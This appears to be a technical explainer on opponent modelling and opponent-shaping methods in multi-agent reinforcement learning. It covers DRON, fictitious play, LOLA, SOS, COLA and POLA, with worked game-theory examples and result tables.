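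The first test was a one-on-one football game on a 6 × 9 grid, with 1 point for a goal. A hand-written opponent chose at random before each game whether to attack or only to defend. DRON's opponent statistics included how often the opponent had approached or avoided the agent, its latest move and how often the agent had lost the ball to it. Over the last ten rounds of evaluation, the plain DQN averaged 0.616 points per game, DRON with concatenation 0.660 and DRON with experts 0.675. He and colleagues also tested the agents against each mode separately and trained two specialist DQNs for comparison:

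| Agent | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, concatenation | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |
| DQN trained on the attacker only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| DQN trained on the defender only | −0.272 | 0.504 |

DRON's advantage comes entirely from games against the attacker. Against the defender, all three agents trained on both modes score about the same as the specialist.

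The second test used quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. He et al. took the opponents' behaviour from the logs of 3,610 online players. The statistics were each opponent's average buzzing point, error rate and number of questions answered. An agent that ignored opponents averaged 0.80 points, the plain DQN 0.95, DRON with concatenation 1.04 and DRON with experts 1.29. The difference was largest against people who waited until the last quarter of the question. The plain DQN lost 1.01 points per question to them because it buzzed too early, while the two versions of DRON gained 0.81 and 0.56.

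DRON thus exploits its opponents' habits using only their visible behaviour and its own rewards. But none of these opponents was learning. The football opponent switched between two fixed programs, and the quiz players' buzzes came from existing logs, so the players could not react to the agent.

### What the model should predict

Predicting an opponent accurately helps an agent only if the prediction affects what the agent should do. When He and colleagues also trained DRON to predict when its quiz bowl opponent would buzz, the concatenation version's score rose from 1.04 to 1.34, but the expert version's fell from 1.29 to 1.00.

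Many later methods predict the opponent's next action, and some predict a future state of the game. Each trains a network to compress recent play into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a second network can recover the prediction target. The agent's policy then takes the embedding as an extra input that summarises the opponent's intent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single target is right for every game. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next action matters, while a chess player also has to think about later positions.

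They trained separate embeddings for four targets: the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. They then gave agents one embedding each and compared them in four environments. Every embedding did poorly in at least one of them:

- In a predator-prey chase and a food-gathering game, the embedding for future rewards did best.
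- The same embedding struggled in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, where the embeddings for the opponent's observations and for future states did best. The opponent's observations include its hidden card.
- The embedding for the next action was generally weak but did well in simulated football.

Their own method, MIX, computes all four embeddings and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the policy. It matched the best single embedding in the chase, beat all four in food gathering and football, and did slightly worse than the best one in Kuhn poker. Fixing the target in advance can also be worse than not modelling the opponent at all. An earlier method that predicts future states scored below an agent with no opponent model in one version of the chase, where the agent could see only part of the field.

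MIX needs more access than DRON during training, because the designer has to record what the opponents see and do. During play, MIX uses only the agent's own observations and actions. The opponents come from a fixed set and do not learn. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave opponents that evolve between interactions to future work.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a fitted opponent

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with γ at 0.96, multiplying a return by 1 − γ, or 0.04, converts it into an average per step. The returns of −25 and −48 against tit-for-tat become −1 for always cooperating and −1.92 for always defecting. The table gives the agent's average for three policies against three fitted opponents:

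| Fitted opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −1.92 | −1 |
| Random, cooperates half the time | −2 | −1 | −1.52 |
| Always cooperates | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that best-responds to its model, or modeller, therefore cooperates with tit-for-tat, defects against a random opponent and exploits an unconditional cooperator.

Between these cases, the answer depends on how strongly the opponent reacts. With these payoffs, cooperating gives the agent 1 point less in the current round, and the opponent's cooperation gives it 2 points more in the next. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the agent's last move, and the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the opponent cooperates next by d. Cooperating is better for the agent if 2 × 0.96 × d is greater than 1, so d has to exceed about 0.52.

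Plain fictitious play cannot detect this reciprocity. It keeps a single tally of the opponent's moves, and defection is the best reply to any such tally, so against tit-for-tat it ends up in mutual defection. To detect reciprocity, the agent needs a separate tally for each outcome of the previous round, and it must have tried both moves. An agent that has always defected has only seen tit-for-tat cooperate once and then defect in every later round, so it has no evidence that cooperation would be returned.

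Suppose the opponent is a naive learner that currently cooperates with probability one half. The modeller fits this behaviour and defects. The opponent then earns more by cooperating less, so it learns to defect too, and both end up earning −2.

If the agent had played tit-for-tat, each cooperative move would have lost the opponent 1 point and gained it 1.92 from the next round. The opponent's gradient would have pointed towards cooperation, and both players could have reached −1. A modeller responds to reciprocity that already exists, but it has no incentive to introduce any, because in its model the opponent stays random whatever the agent does. Switching to tit-for-tat therefore appears to lower the agent's payoff from −1 to −1.52.

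### When the opponent changes faster than the model

Fictitious play gives every past round the same weight. If an opponent shows heads for 200 rounds and then switches permanently to tails, the matcher needs another 200 rounds to switch too. Against an opponent that is learning, the model averages over policies that the opponent has mostly abandoned.

The simplest remedy is to give older rounds less weight. If the matcher multiplies all its counts by 0.9 after every round, it follows the switch after seven rounds. However, its estimate becomes noisier because it now rests on roughly the last ten rounds. Against a fixed opponent that shows heads 55% of the time, the matcher would wrongly choose tails in about a third of the rounds.

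Forgetting can also help players coordinate. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that fictitious play can fail even in some games where the players want to coordinate. If players eventually forget old actions and add small random changes to their play, they coordinate in the long run with probability one. In games with an unstable equilibrium, however, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) find that when players give recent rounds more weight, average play often converges while beliefs and strategies continue to cycle.

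The lag matters more when an agent trains on imagined games against its model. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the difference between the return in such games and the return against the real opponents, when the agent imagines k steps from a recorded situation. The bound multiplies the error of each opponent model by k + 1. It also contains a term, which shrinks as k grows, for how far all the policies have moved since the recording. Longer imagined games thus reduce the effect of old data but increase the effect of a bad model. The less accurate an opponent model is, the fewer steps the method uses it for before asking the real opponent what it would do, which requires an opponent that is willing to answer.

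A mixture of experts can respond quickly when an opponent switches between behaviours seen in training, but an opponent that is still learning may arrive at a policy that none of the experts covers. LeMOL and LILI address this by modelling how the opponent changes.

### When the model is wrong

A best response to a model can do badly against anyone who behaves differently. In the football game, the DQN trained only against the defender scored 0.504 against it but lost to the attacker, averaging −0.272.

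An opponent can also create the error deliberately. Suppose the mismatcher knows that the matcher uses fictitious play and chooses heads when the counts are tied. The mismatcher can then predict the matcher's every move and win every round by alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails. The matcher correctly counts an almost even split between heads and tails, but this doesn't help it predict the next move because the counts ignore the order of the moves.

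One defence is smooth fictitious play, which responds less sharply to the opponent's record. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ηπ), where π is the action's expected payoff against that record and η sets how strongly the player favours the best action. Roughgarden shows that this rule is equivalent to a no-regret algorithm, whose average regret after T rounds with n actions is at most of the order of √(log n / T), whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, at least one of always playing heads and always playing tails would have broken even or better, so the matcher's average loss goes to zero. The smooth version also avoids the slow convergence of the original. In a zero-sum game, the number of rounds it needs to reach a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

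Smooth fictitious play limits regret but doesn't specify how far to trust a given model. Michael Johanson and colleagues addressed this in 2007 with the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes the opponent must follow the fitted model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. The agent then finds an equilibrium of this modified game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. This strategy is an ordinary best response to the model when p is 1 and an equilibrium strategy that ignores the model when p is 0.

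Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and a fitted model in which the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The solutions are:

| Trust in the model, p | Agent's strategy | Average if the model is right | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
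| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the worst-case loss. It never plays scissors, which would lose to the predicted rock, and it plays rock a third of the time. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 0.33 points per round on average, compared with 1 point if it always played paper.

In a zero-sum game, this requires no more access than fictitious play, because the opponent's payoffs are the agent's own with the sign reversed. In a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would also have to know or guess the opponent's payoffs to predict what the opponent would do when free to choose.

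## Differentiating through the opponent's update: LOLA

An agent that best-responds to a fitted model ignores how its own policy affects what the opponent learns next. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues added this effect to the agent's gradient. To their knowledge, LOLA was the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning designed to shape how other agents learn.

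### The derivation

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the policy parameters of the agent and its opponent, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

its return after the opponent has taken one more learning step, Δθ₂. The agent assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ = h∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and h is the look-ahead rate.

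Foerster and colleagues simplify this objective with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the effect of a small step by its size times the current slope:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The final product is large when the opponent's step points in a direction that raises the agent's return. Both of its factors depend on θ₁. Differentiating ∇₂V₁ gives the anticipating term, which Foerster and colleagues drop because they want to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning. They leave the effect of restoring it to later work. Differentiating Δθ₂ gives the shaping term, so the update is

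θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + h(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂],

where δ is the agent's own learning rate.

∇₁∇₂V₂ is a table of mixed second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of agent and opponent parameters. Each entry measures how fast the slope of the opponent's return along the opponent's parameter changes as the agent's parameter increases. In the two-firm game, the table had a single entry, −1.

### Why the update favours reciprocity

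A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows how the shaping term works. The opponent cooperates in every round with probability y. The agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and q after it defects. With γ at 0.96 and returns expressed as averages per step, the slope of the opponent's return with respect to y, calculated here from the payoffs, is 1.92(p − q) − 1. The opponent loses 1 point now by cooperating, and 1.92(p − q) is the value of the extra cooperation it receives in the next round.

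If all three probabilities start at one half, the slope is −1 and a naive opponent learns to defect. The agent's gradient at this point has these parts:

| Agent's parameter | Own gradient | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| p, cooperation after the opponent cooperates | −0.48 | +3.84h |
| q, cooperation after the opponent defects | −0.48 | −3.84h |

The agent's own gradient lowers both probabilities, since each cooperative move loses the agent a point. The shaping term raises p and lowers q because both changes make cooperation more profitable for the opponent, and the opponent's cooperation earns the agent 2 points. If h is above 0.125, p rises while q falls. Once the gap between them exceeds about 0.52, the opponent's slope becomes positive and a naive opponent learns to cooperate.

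The calculation gives no weight to the opponent's welfare. The agent learns to reciprocate only because doing so shifts the opponent's gradient in a direction that benefits the agent. Reciprocity also requires a high enough look-ahead rate. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found that every method they compared learned to defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, whereas LOLA learned tit-for-tat at a rate of 1.

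### Estimating the shaping term from play

With memory-one policies, the agent can calculate every term exactly. With neural networks it has to estimate them from samples of play, and the mixed second derivatives are the difficult part. The estimator that Foerster and colleagues derive uses the score of each move, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the move's probability. For an ordinary gradient, an agent multiplies each of its rewards by the sum of the scores of its moves so far and averages over many episodes. For the mixed derivatives, it uses the opponent's rewards and the scores of both players:

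∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[Σₜ γᵗr₂(t) · (Σ ∇₁ log π₁) (Σ ∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ]

Here r₂(t) is the opponent's reward in round t, π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the moves the players made, and the inner sums run over all moves up to round t.

In a single round of matching pennies where each player's parameter is its probability of heads and both parameters are one half, the score of heads is 2 and the score of tails is −2. If the coins match, the product of the two players' scores is 4 and the mismatcher's reward is −1, and if they differ, the product is −4 and the reward is 1. Multiplying the product by the reward gives −4 for every sample, which is the exact mixed derivative of the mismatcher's expected reward.

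In longer games the estimate is correct on average but noisy, because the formula multiplies each reward by the scores of all earlier moves, whether or not those moves affected the reward. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* still lists this noise among LOLA's main limitations.

Deriving such estimators by hand is laborious, and the usual shortcut can give wrong answers. Machine-learning software differentiates formulas automatically, but it cannot differentiate through a random draw. Programmers therefore write a substitute formula called a surrogate loss, whose derivative is the gradient estimate they want. This formula treats sampled rewards as constants, which keeps the first derivative correct but can drop terms from the second. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-parameter example in which the true second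 derivative is −4 and the surrogate gives −2.

Their remedy is to multiply each reward by exp(τ − τ̄). Here τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the random choices that influenced the reward, and τ̄ is the same number, which the software treats as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative is the factor times the derivative of τ, so the software can differentiate it again. They prove by induction that the estimates are correct on average for derivatives of every order.

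With DiCE, an agent can differentiate LOLA's whole look-ahead objective automatically, which also restores the anticipating term. The original DiCE requires sampled rewards. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) also lets the agent use a critic, a network that predicts returns, so its designer can reduce noise by accepting some bias.

### Results with full access

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents in each of two iterated games, with exact gradients and again with sampled ones. In matching pennies they lowered γ from 0.96 to 0.9, which made learning more stable. The first two columns of results are for the prisoner's dilemma and the last two for matching pennies:

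| Pair | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per step | Equilibrium play | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The tit-for-tat percentages are hard to interpret. The 20.8% for naive learners cannot be the share of pairs that cooperated, because if a fifth of the pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, the average reward would have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98. The rewards are clearer evidence, and they have been replicated. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* repeated the exact version with the same payoffs and reports −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

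In matching pennies, naive learners moved to nearly deterministic policies, which an opponent can easily exploit, and kept changing them. LOLA agents settled on playing heads half the time. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent gains less from exploiting a bias in its opponent's play because doing so would make it more exploitable after the opponent's next learning step.

They also matched different methods against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the average reward of the row's method first:

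| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 / −1.99 | −1.54 / −1.28 | −1.46 / −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 / −1.54 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.14 / −1.17 |

LOLA earns −1.28 against a naive learner, which earns −1.54. But the naive learner also does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, so LOLA, unlike the shaping firm, does not gain at its opponent's expense. The incentives also differ from those in the two-firm game. An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its opponent uses, and two LOLA agents do better than two naive learners.

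Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. Against LOLA it earns −1.17, which is worse than the −1.04 it could have earned with ordinary LOLA, and its opponent's return falls to −1.14. Agents in this game therefore have no incentive to keep deepening their look-ahead. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that two LOLA agents may be in equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules, but they do not prove it. They also leave open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching over whole policies instead of following gradients.

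In a round-robin tournament, exact LOLA played four older methods for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. Two were forms of Q-learning, one of which also accounted for the opponent's actions. The other two were policy hill-climbing, which shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimated value, and WoLF, which learns faster when it is losing. LOLA earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. An agent that plays an even mix of heads and tails breaks even against every opponent, so it cannot exploit their biases.

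The Coin Game experiment used the sampled version with recurrent networks. Over ten training runs, around 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour, while naive learners collected coins regardless of colour.

### What LOLA has to know

A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next step by reading the opponent's parameters, θ₂, and assuming that the opponent follows gradient ascent with learning rate h. It also needs the opponent's payoffs. The exact version uses a formula for V₂, and the sampled version uses the opponent's reward in every round.

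Foerster and colleagues also describe a version that replaces θ₂ with parameters fitted to the opponent's moves, but it still needs the payoffs and the assumed learning rule.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes opponent shaping as differentiating through any rule that updates an opponent's internal state in response to the agent's behaviour. When that state is the opponent's policy parameters θ₂ and the rule is gradient ascent, the result is LOLA, with its mixed second derivatives. When the state is instead a belief with a simple update formula, the agent has far fewer quantities to calculate.

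### The false assumption in self-play

Two LOLA agents wrongly treat each other as naive learners. This did no visible harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does in the tandem game of Letcher and colleagues. The riders push with forces x and y and try to minimise their losses, which are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y respectively.

Two naive learners stop at x + y = 1, where each rider's own gradient is zero and their losses average 0. The shaping term is not zero there, so two LOLA riders push harder. With learning and look-ahead rates of 0.1, they stop at x + y = 4/3, where their losses average 4/9. Lower rates reduce the overshoot but slow learning.

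The naive riders come to rest at stable fixed points. A fixed point is one where every player's own gradient is zero, and it is stable if, to a first approximation, the players' gradients never push them further away after a small displacement. Letcher and colleagues prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria because some equilibria are poor targets for learning. For example, if one player controls x, the other controls y, and both want to minimise xy, then (0, 0) is an equilibrium because neither can gain by moving alone. But they can reduce their losses without limit if one raises x while the other lowers y.

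### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues repair LOLA with Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which uses all three parts of the gradient and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. At p = 1, SOS is LOLA with the anticipating term restored. At p = 0, it is LookAhead, their name for Zhang and Lesser's policy prediction. LookAhead preserves fixed points, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

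SOS recalculates p at every step and uses the smaller of two values:

1. If the shaping term pushes against the LookAhead step, the method reduces p until at least a chosen fraction of the LookAhead step remains. Otherwise this value of p is 1.
2. If the players' own gradients are small, which is a sign that a fixed point may be near, p is the squared length of those gradients taken together. Otherwise this value is 1.

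Suppose the tandem riders are at x + y = 1.2 with a learning rate of 0.1. LookAhead would lower each rider's force by 0.032, while LOLA would raise it by 0.016. With Letcher and colleagues' settings for this game, the first rule sets p to one third, so each force falls by 0.016. At x + y = 1.1, the second rule lowers p to 0.08. The shaping term therefore fades as the riders approach x + y = 1.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, for a small enough learning rate, LookAhead and SOS converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it. They also show that agents starting from random parameters almost never settle at strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction of escape. These results apply to games with any number of players, provided the losses are smooth and the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at the fixed point.

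Across 300 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA reached almost identical losses and policies, with most policies close to tit-for-tat. Across 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of 0 and LOLA 4/9. SOS thus kept the cooperation that LOLA's shaping produced in the prisoner's dilemma and avoided most of the harm it caused in the tandem game. But an SOS agent still assumes its opponent is a naive learner, even when that opponent also uses SOS.

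### COLA and the search for consistency

Letcher and colleagues had suggested that this false prediction caused the overshoot in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues tested the idea by removing it. One way to remove the false prediction is to raise the order of LOLA. A first-order agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner, a second-order agent assumes its opponent is a first-order agent, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, two agents that use the limiting update predict each other correctly. Willi and colleagues call such a pair of updates consistent.

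The updates do not always converge as the order of LOLA increases. In the tandem game with learning and look-ahead rates of 1, starting from x = y = 0, a naive rider raises its force by 2. A first-order LOLA rider raises it by 6, a second-order rider by 14 and a third-order rider by 30. Each additional order also requires higher derivatives.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, avoids this sequence. It uses two neural networks, one for each player, which receive both players' policy parameters and return an update. Consistency requires each player's update, f₁ or f₂, to be a gradient step on its own loss, L₁ or L₂, after it accounts for the other's update:

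f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)
f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Here α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. COLA samples many pairs of policies and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. This training requires only second derivatives. COLA then uses the networks to update the players' policies. It needs full access to both players' losses and parameters.

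Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can also move players away from stable fixed points, and COLA's riders overshot in the experiments too. For α = 0.1, one of their formulas for a consistent pair of updates brings the riders to rest at x + y ≈ 1.17, where their losses average 0.2. This overshoot is smaller than LOLA's. The false prediction can make the overshoot worse, but even with correct predictions, each rider still has an incentive to influence the other.

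The equations can also have more than one solution. For α = 1 in the tandem game, both riders can use −2(x + y + 1) as their update, or both can use −½(x + y − 2). At x + y = 1, the first update lowers each force by 4 and the second raises it by 0.5. Consistency alone therefore does not determine how players should learn, although COLA found similar solutions each time Willi and colleagues retrained it.

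COLA's clearest advantage is stability at high look-ahead rates. In the zero-sum game where one player minimises xy and the other maximises it, LOLA and SOS diverge from every starting point other than (0, 0) whenever α exceeds 1, while the consistent linear update converges at any positive rate. From (1, 0) with α = 2, one step of LOLA with all three parts leads to (−7, 2), and one consistent step leads to about (0.11, 0.22).

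COLA was also the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split in the ultimatum game at high look-ahead rates, though every method, including COLA, reached the unfair split at low rates. In the prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy that resembled tit-for-tat, but its updates were far from consistent. Willi and colleagues leave larger settings and games with more than two players to future work.

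The Taylor approximation can also matter. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both lose 100 points if neither swerves. At high look-ahead rates, LOLA with the approximation crashed, as did SOS. COLA and a version of LOLA that differentiates the full objective instead both learned to swerve.

In competitive gradient descent, both players move to the equilibrium of a simplified local game. Willi and colleagues also showed that a series of approximations to this method reproduces higher orders of LookAhead, correcting the inventors' claim that the series reproduces those of LOLA. LookAhead has no shaping term, which explains why competitive gradient descent remains stable in the tandem game but defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

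### Shaping as a choice between equilibria

The overshoot matters less if agents use shaping only to choose which equilibrium they approach and then stop shaping. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) studies this use of shaping. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Existing theory shows that ordinary gradient learners converge to certain stable equilibria once they are close enough, but not which one they will reach from a given start.

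Shcherbinin and colleagues study Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that differentiates through several future updates instead of one. Its gradient includes a correction for the agent's effect on the opponent's future updates, as in LOLA, and another for the agent's effect on its own future updates. They measured how often each correction led to cooperation over 100 runs in the stag hunt and the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player that expects the other to defect should defect too, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

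| Corrections used | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own future updates | 27% | 8% |
| Opponent's future updates | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

All of the improvement in the stag hunt, and nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma, comes from the correction for the opponent's updates. The 95% confidence intervals for the stag hunt overlap slightly, but a separate test on a grid of 441 starting points supports the result. In that test, the share of starting points that led to cooperation grew from 27.0% to 42.6%. Meta-MAPG reached cooperation from 72 points where ordinary learners failed, and the reverse never happened. Ordinary learners with larger steps reached cooperation from only 27.2% of the points, so the size of the updates does not explain the gain.

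Shcherbinin and colleagues argue mathematically that shaping enlarges an equilibrium's basin if the correction pulls players towards the equilibrium when they are near it. In the stag hunt, they found that the correction pointed mostly towards mutual cooperation across the grid, but they did not measure the condition itself and cannot guarantee that it holds in other games.

Shaping also moves the resting point, so they propose shaping first and then reducing the correction to zero, a schedule they call shape-then-cool. SOS likewise weakens shaping near a fixed point, but it responds to the current gradients, whereas shape-then-cool can switch at a preset time. If the players are in the right basin when shaping ends and stay there, ordinary gradient learning takes them to the original equilibrium. Over 80 runs of the stag hunt, the players reached cooperation in 42.5% of runs with this schedule,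 41.25% with permanent shaping and 31.25% without shaping. The schedule kept the benefit of shaping but showed no measurable advantage over leaving the correction on.

The results with neural networks are much weaker. In a cooking game where two players on opposite sides of a counter have to make soup together, agents that corrected only for each other's updates had the highest average return, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But almost all of that average came from one run that scored 117, and the median was zero for every method. The agents didn't learn the task in any of the 25 runs that switched shaping off at a preset time. In a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with neural networks, agents learned to defect under every method that Shcherbinin and colleagues tried.

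## LOLA and POLA when the opponent's policy has to be inferred

A LOLA agent that cannot read its opponent's parameters can fit a model to the opponent's moves and use the model's parameters instead. The agent then differentiates through a simulated learning step of the model, so it combines the two approaches. Foerster and colleagues call this method LOLA with opponent modelling, or LOLA-OM.

### Fitting the model and simulating its update

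The agent first chooses a form for the model, such as a table of probabilities or a neural network. It then looks for the parameters θ̂₂ that make the observed moves as probable as possible:

θ̂₂ = argmax over θ₂ of Σₜ log π(uₜ | sₜ, θ₂)

Here uₜ is the opponent's move in round t and sₜ is the situation in which the opponent made it. This is a maximum-likelihood fit. If the model is a table, the fitted probability of each move in each situation is how often the opponent made that move there. For example, if the opponent cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the fitted probability is 0.75. If the model is a neural network, the agent trains it to predict the opponent's move from the situation.

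Zhao and colleagues set out the whole process as a loop:

1. Play real games against the opponent and record its moves.
2. Adjust the previous opponent model to fit the new record.
3. Simulate games against the model, let the model take a learning step, and differentiate through that step.
4. Update the agent's own policy and return to step 1.

Because the opponent keeps learning, Foerster and colleagues fit the model to the most recent data. In their experiments, both players update their policies only between batches of games. They compare this arrangement to a fleet of self-driving cars whose owner collects data and periodically sends out a new policy.

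The record also has to cover the situations in which LOLA needs the opponent's response to calculate its update, including mutual defection. If two players each cooperate with probability 0.99 in every round, they both defect in about one round in 10,000, so the agent has almost no evidence of how the opponent responds to mutual defection.

### The Coin Game with real and fitted parameters

Foerster and colleagues repeated their Coin Game experiment with fitted opponent parameters, again over ten training runs. The share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%, and the agents scored lower and learned less stably. Agents that ignore colour would have a share of about 50%, so fitting removed roughly two thirds of the improvement over this baseline.

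They attribute the gap to redundancy in neural networks, which prevents the agent from recovering the opponent's exact weights from its moves, and they say the wrong weights add noise and bias to the shaping term. The experiment does not separate this effect from ordinary errors in predicting the opponent's moves, which would also distort the update.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the update undetermined

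Reordering the weights within a layer, the example of redundancy that Foerster and colleagues give, does no harm by itself. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) explains that if a reordering leaves a network's loss unchanged, it reorders the gradient in the same way. After a gradient step, the network therefore behaves as it would have without the reordering. LOLA's shaping term doesn't change either, because it is a sum of products of matching gradient entries, whose order doesn't matter.

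Rescaling the weights, by contrast, changes the effect of a gradient step. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes the rescaling for the ReLU, a common type of hidden unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weight into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weight out of it cancels the change, so the network behaves as before. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), some researchers deliberately move a network between settings with equal loss because the move changes the gradient.

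The simplified prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of LOLA shows how much this can matter. The opponent cooperates with probability y in every round, and the agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and q after it defects. Suppose the opponent's policy is a network with a single ReLU unit, so y = ab, where a is the weight into the unit and b is the weight out of it. y, p and q all start at one half, and the opponent's learning rate and the agent's look-ahead rate are both 0.1.

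The opponent's step then changes y by roughly a² + b² times as much as if it adjusted y directly. The shaping term is larger by the same factor. For two pairs of weights, the results are:

| Opponent's weights (a / b) | Cooperation now | Cooperation after one gradient step | LOLA gradient for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 2 / 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +1.08 |

An observer sees the opponent cooperate half the time in both cases. The agent learns to return cooperation less often if the fit happens to find the first pair of weights, and more often if it finds the second. More data would not help, because both models already give the correct probability of every move.

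### How LOLA depends on the agent's own parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how the agent represents its own policy. Zhao and colleagues applied a single LOLA update to two networks with the same architecture and policy but different weights, and the updated networks had very different probabilities of cooperating.

The way a policy is represented can even determine whether LOLA agents cooperate at all. A memory-one policy normally has one parameter for each of its five situations. Each parameter sets the log-odds of cooperating in that situation, which is the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. Zhao and colleagues changed the basis of these parameters. They kept the parameter for when the agent has just cooperated and the opponent has defected, and subtracted twice its value from the log-odds in each of the other four situations.

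The new parameters can express every policy the old ones could, but a gradient step changes the policy differently. Suppose a step in the old parameters would lower all five log-odds by 1. The same gradient step in the new parameters lowers four of them by 15 and raises by 7 the fifth, which is for cooperating after the opponent has defected against a cooperative move. The shared parameter dominates because a small increase in it lowers four log-odds at once.

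LOLA agents never learned tit-for-tat with the new parameters. They learned to defect in the first round and in every situation that follows from it. They would have cooperated only after a round in which they cooperated and their opponent defected, which never happened because they never cooperated.

### Measuring distance between policies

Zhao and colleagues designed Proximal LOLA, or POLA, to remove this dependence. An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the agent's return, minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the old and new parameters. The penalty causes the dependence, because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the resulting policies behave.

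POLA penalises the distance between the old and new policies instead, and uses the return itself in place of the straight-line approximation. Its ideal version, written here in terms of returns, is:

θ₁′ = argmax over θ of [V₁(θ, θ₂′(θ)) − β_out D(θ₁, θ)]
θ₂′(θ) = argmax over φ of [V₂(θ, φ) − β_in D(θ₂, φ)]

The second line is the agent's prediction of the opponent's next policy. The prediction depends on θ, the agent's own new parameters, so the agent still accounts for its influence on what the opponent learns. β_out and β_in set how strongly each player avoids large changes to its policy. D measures the difference between the policies that two sets of parameters produce.

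In their experiments, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over situations. If the probability of cooperating in one situation changes from y to y′, the divergence there is

y log(y/y′) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − y′)).

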